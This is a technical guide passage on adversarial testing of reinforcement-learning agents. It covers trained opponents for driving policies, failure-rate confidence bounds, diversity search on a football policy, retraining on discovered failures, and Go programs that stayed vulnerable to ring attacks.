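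A flat learning curve doesn't prove that the opponent has found the worst case, so it helps to train the opponent from several random seeds. Giamattei and colleagues ran each method 20 times on each route. A tester who keeps only the most damaging opponent should measure the failure rate again on new episodes, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be partly luck.

### Random and search-based baselines

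The next check is whether the trained opponent finds more failures than a simpler method with the same budget. That budget should include training. For example, Humeniuk and colleagues included training runs in their adversary's total of 4,000.

The comparison also has to measure failures the same way for each method. Haq and colleagues reported in 2023 that MORLOT, a test generator based on reinforcement learning, outperformed random testing. When Giamattei and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found a setting that turned off the simulator's collision sensors for random testing. Without the sensors, the software detected a collision only if the calculated distance reached zero, so it missed many. The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour run, including collisions, lane departures and other broken requirements.

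| Route | MORLOT | Random, without sensors | Random, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

With the sensors off, MORLOT and random testing matched the original results. With the sensors on, random testing did about as well as MORLOT. MORLOT stored what it learned in a table with a separate row for each exact state, and it rarely met the same state twice. The neural-network opponent that Giamattei and colleagues trained did better, causing about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes.

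*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with cross-entropy, a search-based method that tries many settings of a scripted manoeuvre and then concentrates on settings close to the most successful ones. *Falsification* means searching for a case that violates a stated requirement. In this study, the adversary drove ahead of several cars with adaptive cruise control and had to make them crash while staying safe itself.

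| Scenario | Method | Failures in 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| One lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

The last column follows from the two before it. With several lanes, reinforcement learning found more failures per simulation but fewer per hour. Chang and colleagues don't report the training time for reinforcement learning separately. If the 1,000 simulations exclude training, it found even fewer failures per hour than the table shows.

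They also measured how well the failures covered the range of possible crashes, using features such as which cars collided and how often the adversary accelerated hard. In the one-lane scenario, reinforcement learning found a fifth as many failures but covered the range slightly better on both measures. With several lanes, each method did better on one measure. These figures are averages over only four runs, and the count of 104 has a standard deviation of 49, so the small differences in coverage are weak evidence.

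### What no failures in 1,000 episodes proves

If the ego agent fails with probability $p$ in each independent episode, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, because an ego agent with a higher rate would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once. This is a weak guarantee for driving. If each episode covers 400 metres, a failure rate of 0.3% means one failure every 133 km on average.

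The bound applies only to the opponent in the test and to the starting situations that the tester sampled. The opponent must also be frozen, since one that is still training may change slightly between episodes. If the tester divides the 1,000 episodes equally among five opponents, the 0.3% bound applies to their average failure rate, and the bound for each opponent is 1.5%.

Repeated episodes can make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose the simulator and both policies are deterministic, and the tester runs 50 starting situations 20 times each. The 20 runs from each situation are identical, so there are only 50 independent results, and the bound is 5.8%.

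### Failures that ordinary sampling missed

In 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* showed that random testing can easily miss failures. The DeepMind team trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling, using about 300,000 episodes for each. From random starting poses, the median agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes, as long as the training, would still have had a 6.5% chance of finding no falls. The team's guided search needed a median of 33 episodes to make an agent fall.

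The search used a neural network to predict whether the agent would fall from a given pose. The final agent fell too rarely to provide enough training data, so the network learned from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. The search then drew many random poses and ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The researchers acknowledge that this method assumes the final agent still fails in similar ways to the earlier versions.

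They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. In random tests, 36 of the versions never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The guided test quickly exposed the weaker versions, and the version they chose using it was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose using random tests.

Rerunning the situations in which an agent failed during training uses fewer resources, but it found no failures for one humanoid. The records can also be out of date. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reran recorded situations with the final version of each agent. The failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4% for a parking agent but rose from 11.5% to 12.8% for a self-driving toy car.

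### Counting failures and counting kinds of failure

A search that starts from known failures can reach a high count by finding the same ones again. Xu and colleagues therefore count a failure as new only if its starting situation differs from that of every recorded failure. A slightly different starting situation can still lead to the same failure, so they also group failures by how the agent moved. Because the number of groups is a choice, they repeated the comparison with every number from 2 to 40.

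Humeniuk and colleagues reduced about 200 failures to about 12 patterns, so the number of failures a test finds can be much larger than the number of distinct patterns. A method that finds 200 versions of one late-braking crash may be less useful than one that finds five different crashes.

*Quality-diversity search* looks for variety from the start. It keeps an archive with one slot for each combination of chosen features and tries to fill each slot with the most serious failure it can find. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) describes a related approach that searches for probable failures and varied situations at the same time.

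Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, applied quality-diversity search to TiZero, a policy that had trained for 45 days to play simulated football with 11 players a side. Their method, MADRID, divides the pitch into 160 areas for the position of the ball. It also uses 51 reference policies, which are earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots. The archive has a slot for each combination of area and reference policy, or 8,160 in all. MADRID first fills some slots with random situations, then repeats these steps:

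1. Choose a stored situation and its reference policy.
2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. From the new positions, play the reference policy against TiZero, and TiZero against itself.
4. Estimate TiZero's regret over four repetitions, and store the new situation if its slot is empty or holds one with lower regret.

The estimated regret in starting situation $\theta$ is

$$V^\theta(\pi_{ref}, \pi_{ego}) - V^\theta(\pi_{ego}, \pi_{ego})$$

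where $V$ is the average score of the first team, with 1 for scoring, −1 for conceding and 0 if nobody scores.

In random situations, the reference policies did slightly worse than TiZero on average, but in about 90% of the situations that MADRID found, a supposedly weaker reference policy did better than TiZero. A baseline that kept the same archive but tried new random situations instead of altering stored ones fell behind MADRID as the search went on.

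One weakness, such as shooting from narrow angles, can fill many of the archive's 8,160 slots. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the situations with the highest regret and identified recurring problems. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, scored own goals under no pressure, couldn't stop an opponent who ran slowly with the ball, and shot from narrow angles. Some slots may also show high regret only by chance, since MADRID keeps the highest regret from only four repetitions. A tester should replay the stored situations with new random seeds before counting them.

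How varied a set of failures appears depends on the features used to describe them. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, used quality-diversity search to test a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft. They described each landing by where the craft first touched the ground and how fast it was falling. One search covered 189% more kinds of faulty landing than random testing, but the final positions of the failed craft were less varied. The researchers suggest that the craft touched down in many places and then hit the same edge of the landscape. For driving, features such as which car changed lanes and which car struck the other are probably more useful than position on the road.

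### A test matrix

A tester can compare versions of an ego agent in a table with a row for each version and a column for each opponent objective. In this invented example, each percentage is the average failure rate against five opponents trained from different seeds.

| Ego agent | Own reward only | Own plus adversarial reward | Crash bonus | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.4% | 12% | 71% | 4% |
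| Version B | 1.6% | 5% | 74% | 2% |
| Version A with a planted flaw | 3% | 41% | 96% | 19% |

For the first three columns of figures, the tester trains new opponents against each version with the same budget. The held-out opponents were trained against an older ego agent, using a combination of their own reward and an adversarial one. They are the same for every row, and nobody used them to develop the versions or choose the weights. They cause fewer failures because they were not trained against these versions.

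Version A does better against opponents with only their own goals, and version B does better against opponents that also seek failures. The held-out column supports B's advantage, so that advantage doesn't depend entirely on the opponents trained for this comparison. In the crash bonus column, A and B differ by only three percentage points, which may be due to the random seeds.

It would be a mistake to average the first three columns and declare B the winner by 26.9% to 27.8%. The crash bonus column dominates both averages, and adding another column could reverse the order. A better approach is to ask how often the ego agent will meet each kind of driver. Let $h$ be the share of encounters that resemble the second column of figures, with the rest resembling the first. The two versions then fail equally often when

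$$0.4(1-h) + 12h = 1.6(1-h) + 5h$$

This gives an $h$ of about 15%. Deliberately hostile drivers are much rarer than that, so A would probably fail less often in ordinary traffic. B would be the better choice where attacks are a serious concern. The calculation is only a rough guide because trained opponents aren't a sample of real drivers, and B's extra failures could be minor contacts.

Before accepting the change in rank, the tester should run version B against the opponents trained on A. If they earn a higher return against B than the opponents trained on B do, the latter have learned badly, and the 5% may be too low.

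### How the simulator limits the result

A well-trained opponent can't expose a defect that the simulator leaves out. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested Autoware Mini, a driving system that also runs on a real car, in both a simple simulator and CARLA. The simple simulator gave the system the true positions of obstacles and used a simplified model of the car's motion. In CARLA, the system had to detect obstacles from simulated laser measurements.

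In one scenario, another car cut in ahead of the car being tested. The researchers ran the search in a simple simulator and in CARLA, with 2.5 hours per run. In the simple simulator, it completed about 610 tests per run but found no failures that could be reproduced in CARLA. In CARLA, it completed 320 tests and found an average of 129 failures.

The two simulators agreed on 78.5% of a sample of Autoware scenarios, but most of the agreement came from scenarios in which nothing went wrong. A tester who uses a simple simulator should therefore rerun the failures and some of the passes in a more detailed one. When Sorokin and colleagues did this for emergency braking, 20% of the sampled passes failed when rerun. CARLA is still a simulator, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a real car would behave the same way.

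### What a test report should state

A failure rate is hard to interpret or reproduce without the details below. The examples describe an invented test.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Ego agent and starting situations | Version A, frozen before the test; 10,000 random starts on a dry two-lane highway |
| Objective | The full reward formula, including any guiding terms |
| Weights | $\alpha$ = 10, on a scale where an uneventful trip earns the opponent 8 |
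| Opponents' powers | One car that can change lanes, brake at up to 8 m/s² and observe all positions exactly |
| Training budget | 2 million steps for each of five seeds, with every result reported; four opponents found the planted flaw |
| Validity rule | Cut-ins must leave at least 17.5 m, measured between the cars' centres |
| Failures discarded | 620 of 900 collisions, or 69%; the testers watched 50 of them |
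| Simulator limits | No sensor errors, rain or pedestrians; 200 passed tests rerun in a detailed simulator |

Discarding failures can change the result considerably, but the share discarded is easy to leave out. In this example, the 900 collisions give a failure rate of 9%, but only 280 satisfy the validity rule, which lowers the rate to 2.8%. A reader who sees only the 2.8% can't tell how much it depends on the 17.5 m limit.

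## Retraining the ego agent on the failures found

Once a test has found failures, the tester can train the ego agent on them and test it again. First, the opponents train against the frozen ego agent. The tester then freezes the opponents, resumes the ego agent's training against them, and freezes the ego agent again to repeat the test. In 2021, Sharif and Marijan proposed finding failures in driving policies and retraining the policies on them. Pighetti, Bellotti and colleagues repeated the cycle several times in *Investigating Adversarial Policy Learning for Robust Agents in Automated Driving Highway Simulations* (2024), and the retrained agent outperformed the original.

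Retraining also gives the tester evidence about the opponent's objective. In the example with five manoeuvres, the ego agent can gain at most its regret against a manoeuvre by retraining on it, which is 5.5 points for the cut-in followed by braking, 1 for crawling and 0 for ramming. If the opponent always rams, the failure rate will stay near 98% however long the ego agent trains.

If a failure disappears after retraining, with the same opponent and starting situations, it was avoidable, because the retrained ego agent found a feasible way of driving that prevented it. Showing this doesn't require a safe-distance rule or an assumed braking limit. A failure that remains may have been unavoidable, or the ego agent may have trained too briefly or lacked an observation it needed.

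The tester also has to look at how the ego agent avoids the failure, because a car can avoid most crashes by hardly driving.

### A car that learned to drive slowly

Doreste, Biagiola and Tonella, in *Adversarial Testing with Reinforcement Learning*, ran the whole loop on a simulated two-lane highway in 2024. The ego car followed one other car. Once a second, it could change lane, speed up, slow down or do nothing. Its reward at each step was

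$$r = 0.4\,s + 0.1\,l - c$$

where $s$ rises from 0 at 20 m/s to 1 at 30 m/s, $l$ is 1 in the right-hand lane, and $c$ is 1 in a collision. The researchers then rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1.

The adversary drove the car in front and started as a copy of the ego car's network, so it already knew how to drive. Its reward had two parts. The first was the ego car's own reward without the collision penalty. The second was adversarial:

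- a penalty for pulling away from the ego car, equal to the difference in speed plus 0.01
- a milder penalty for moving sideways relative to the ego car
- otherwise, a reward of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the distance between the cars
- after a collision, a bonus of a tenth of the driving reward collected so far, plus a tenth of the closeness reward if that had been positive throughout

The adversary's reward is a weighted sum like Wachi's, but it includes no direct penalty for crashing. Doreste and colleagues expected the driving reward to discourage collisions that the ego car couldn't avoid. The only deterrent is therefore losing the reward that the adversary would have earned in the rest of the episode.

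The trained adversaries crashed despite that deterrent, which is strong under the printed formula. An adversary that stayed ahead at 30 m/s for all 30 steps would collect almost 30 points, while one that crashed after three steps would collect at most 6.6. The formula therefore doesn't fully explain what the adversaries learned.

| Car in front | Ego car's failure rate |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1% |
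| Random actions | 39% |
| Trained adversary | 95% |
| Trained adversary, after the ego car's retraining | 0% |

The 1% is an average over ten ego cars, most of which almost never failed. The researchers ran further tests only on the best car, whose failure rate in ordinary traffic was close to zero. They trained ten adversaries against it, and these made it fail in 90–100% of episodes. They then retrained the car ten times against the most damaging adversary. Each retrained car had a failure rate of 0.00 over 20,000 test episodes.

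The 39% suggests that much of the weakness came from inexperience. The ego car had only ever followed a rule-based car, and a car that changes speed and lane at random behaves unusually but is not adversarial.

To see how the repair worked, Doreste and colleagues plotted both cars' speeds in 100 episodes. Before retraining, the ego car reached 30 m/s within about four seconds. The adversary slowed down in front of it and caused a crash after about three seconds. After retraining, the ego car dropped to 20 m/s, the lowest speed it could choose, and stayed there for the full 30 seconds.

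The adversary couldn't choose a speed below 20 m/s either. With both cars at that speed, the gap never closes, so the ego car had found a speed at which this adversary was harmless, without necessarily learning to cope with a car that brakes. On a real road, the car in front can brake to a stop, and a car following at a steady 20 m/s will hit it.

The ego car's reward favored this solution. After rescaling, driving at 20 m/s in the right-hand lane earns 0.73 points per step, or 22 over a full episode. Driving fast and crashing after three steps earns about 2.3. Overtaking ended the episode, so an ego car that passed the adversary after five steps would collect at most 5 points.

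Doreste and colleagues acknowledge that very slow driving may be a poor response to behaviour that is rare on real roads. They suggest reducing the collision penalty from 1 to 0.5 or 0.1 so that the car takes more risks. The smaller penalty would also make slow driving less rewarding because of the rescaling. In the right-hand lane, driving at 20 m/s earns 73% of the reward for driving at 30 m/s with a penalty of 1, but only 33% with a penalty of 0.1.

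### How far apart did the cars start?

The paper gives the starting gap between the cars as 0.5 to 2 m. If that were right, many of the crashes would have been unavoidable. If the adversary slows from 25 to 20 m/s and the ego car does the same one second later, at its next decision, the gap shrinks by 5 m, so an ego car that started 2 m behind would hit the adversary. Dynasto's safe-distance rule requires about 5 m of clear road at 25 m/s, even with a reaction time of 0.2 s. If the 2 m is the distance between the cars' centres, two cars in the same lane would overlap from the start, because cars in this simulator are 5 m long.

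The figure is probably a ratio. According to Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.kinematics*, the simulator has a unitless setting for spacing and places each new car ahead of the last one at a distance of about

$$\text{spacing} \times (12 + v) \times e^{-n/8}$$

where $v$ is the new car's speed in m/s and $n$ is the number of lanes. With two lanes and a speed of 25 m/s, spacings of 0.5 to 2 put the cars' centres 14 to 58 m apart, which leaves 9 to 53 m of clear road. The weights in the paper's reward also match the defaults in the Farama Foundation's highway environment, which has such a spacing setting.

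The test results also support this reading. Starting speeds ranged from 20 to 30 m/s, so an ego car that started 2 m behind a slower car would often have hit it immediately. But the ego car almost never failed behind a rule-based car, and retraining also removed its failures with the adversary.

If the figure is a ratio, every start with both cars at 25 m/s satisfies Dynasto's rule, which requires 10 m between centres. About three quarters of those starts would still be too close under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety with the earlier values, which require 41 m of clear road. So almost all the failures were avoidable in the simulator, but many began with a gap that a cautious driver would already have been widening. An ego car that starts faster than the adversary needs more room under either rule. A tester can prevent this confusion by recording the smallest and largest starting gaps in metres,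 measured between bumpers.

### Choosing scenarios that the ego agent can learn from

*From Attacks to Curricula*, published in June 2026, argues that adversarial training should use only scenarios that a driver could survive. If a crash is unavoidable, the ego agent receives a large penalty whatever it does, so it can't learn which action was better. According to the paper, training on these scenarios can make a policy too cautious or stop it learning altogether. The paper also argues that unsolvable scenarios harm driving in normal traffic, but its main support for this is a citation to earlier work.

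The AlignADV system starts from recordings of real traffic and changes the path of one vehicle near the ego car. A generator proposes 32 paths, and a rule-based expert tests each one by driving the ego car through the scenario. The path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route. The researchers then fine-tune the generator on pairs of one solvable and one unsolvable path, raising the relative probability of the solvable one.

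Fine-tuning reduced the share of unsolvable scenarios from about 4% to 0.1%. The scenarios remained dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of about 0.58 s before and after.

The expert is given the exact future path of every other vehicle, so it may avoid collisions that a driver reacting only to what is visible could not.

AlignADV also chooses which scenarios to practise. A neural network predicts the probability $\hat{p}$ that the current ego agent will succeed in each one. Part of its input is a "behavioural fingerprint", the list of actions that the ego agent would take in 149 standard situations. The probability of choosing scenario $\phi$ for training is proportional to

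$$1 - \hat{p}(\phi)$$

The ego agent thus practises a scenario with a 20% chance of success eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. Without the check for solvability, this rule would waste training on impossible scenarios, which always have the highest weight. The network's predictions needn't be very accurate to be useful. They were correct about 73% of the time overall, but 88.5% of the scenarios with the highest predicted chance of failure did end in failure.

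The researchers trained policies on 382 recordings and tested them on 98 others, in normal traffic and with adversarial changes. The table gives the average crash rate and the average share of the route completed.

| Training | Crashes, normal | Route, normal | Crashes, adversarial | Route, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 18.7% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 65.8% |
| Unrestricted adversarial scenarios | 16.0% | 75.7% | 35.8% | 67.7% |
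| Solvable adversarial scenarios | 14.8% | 77.8% | 33.3% | 70.1% |
| Solvable scenarios chosen by predicted difficulty | 11.8% | 79.3% | 31.4% | 71.7% |

Unrestricted adversarial training improved driving in normal traffic compared with training on recordings alone, so this experiment doesn't show the harm the paper warns about. It is also a weak test, because only about 4% of the unrestricted generator's scenarios were unsolvable. Training against a generator that mostly rams the ego car might do much more damage.

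Removing unsolvable scenarios lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, but this benefit is fairly uncertain because the standard deviation between training runs was 2.6 points with those scenarios removed. Choosing scenarios by predicted difficulty gave a larger improvement of 3 points. The complete method needed 40.6% fewer training steps than unrestricted adversarial training to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%.

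These policies completed more of the route as their crash rate fell, unlike the car that slowed to 20 m/s, so they weren't reducing crashes simply by making less progress. They still crashed in nearly a third of the adversarial scenarios.

### Go programs that stayed vulnerable

Go shows more clearly than driving whether retraining removes a weakness, because a driving agent can protect itself just by slowing down. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested three defences against the ring attack that Wang and colleagues had found on KataGo, each with both the original adversary and new ones.

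KataGo's developer did the first retraining. From December 2022, a small fraction of the program's training games, initially 0.08%, began from hand-written positions based on the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then continued training an adversary against the December 2023 version, and this adversary won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

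Another adversary won 91% of games at 512 positions per move with a quite different attack. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but the later adversary that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version again captured a large ring.

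For the second defence, the researchers trained the adversary and the program in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the program played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Given enough search, it usually learned to beat that adversary and could still beat the earlier ones, probably because its training data included games from all previous rounds.

The final adversary nevertheless won 42% of games against the final program when the program examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not been used in the nine rounds. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program. It won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, again by capturing a ring, but only 4% at 4,096 positions. The defence had made attacks require more computation but had not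 removed the weakness.

The third defence changed the neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might fail to generalise to large rings because it processes the board by combining small local patterns. The researchers therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. An adversary still won 78% of games when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions that expose its mistake.

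*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer networks. The attack succeeded 23.9% of the time against the combined network, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional one. These figures come from 24 games by the original adversary, so they don't show how the combined network would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

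To a human player, the successive ring attacks look much alike and are equally easy to defend against. The programs learned each version without learning the general idea. Similarly, a driving policy could learn to brake for a car that cuts in from the left at 15 m but not for one from the right at 12 m.

### Retesting the repaired agent

Retesting the agent against the opponents used for retraining is worthwhile, but only as a first check. Srinivasan and colleagues ran their retrained car 100 times among adversarial cars and found that it earned more reward and lasted longer than the original, which shows that it learned to handle adversaries of that kind. To find out whether another attack works, the tester has to train new opponents against the repaired agent, with at least the original training budget and several random seeds. Held-out opponents also help, but they can't adapt to the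 repair.

Training new opponents may take more computation than repairing the agent. In the nine rounds of Go training, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. Training the opponents less can make a repair look better than it is. Three of the nine adversaries did relatively badly against the program they were attacking, apparently because their training had got stuck, and the final adversary later beat those versions of the program.

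The tester should also retest against opponents with other objectives, since a repair for one kind of opponent may create a weakness to another. A car that always drives at 20 m/s is safe from the adversary in front of it, but it could be a hazard to traffic approaching from behind at 30 m/s. The highway test couldn't reveal this problem because it had no following car and ended when the ego car overtook the adversary. Opponents that pursue only their own goals would be a good choice for the retest, because they have an ordinary reason to drive fast.

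Every retest needs a measure of progress as well as the failure rate, such as average speed, the share of trips completed or the time spent stationary. In the highway test, the repaired car covered 600 m in 30 seconds at 20 m/s, but it could have covered almost 900 m at its top speed. It helps to set the minimum acceptable progress before retraining, when nobody knows which version will crash least, and to make it stricter than the 30% of the route required in ScenePilot's fine-tuning.

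Mixing ordinary traffic into the retraining makes blanket caution less rewarding. Doreste and colleagues had the adversary in every episode. Suppose it appears in only a share $h$ of them, and otherwise the car in front drives at 30 m/s. Under the ego car's reward, driving at 20 m/s earns 22 points in either case. Driving at 30 m/s earns 30 points behind the ordinary car and about 2.3 if the adversary causes a crash after three seconds. Driving fast is then the better of the two habits when

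$$30(1 - h) + 2.3h > 22$$

or when $h$ is below about 29%. This would also be a bad outcome, because the car would go back to crashing into the adversary. But with both kinds of traffic in training, the ego agent earns most by learning to tell them apart, and slowing down only when the car in front gives it a reason to.

There is no standard proportion of adversarial episodes for retraining. The Go defence made 18% of its games adversarial, to preserve the program's general ability. AlignADV starts with no newly generated adversarial scenarios and raises their share to 90% of episodes by the middle of training, yet its policies also improved in normal traffic. The high share may have done no visible harm because each scenario changes only one vehicle in a real recording and nearly all are solvable. A tester can try two or three proportions and compare the resulting policies on ordinary trips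 and against new adversaries.
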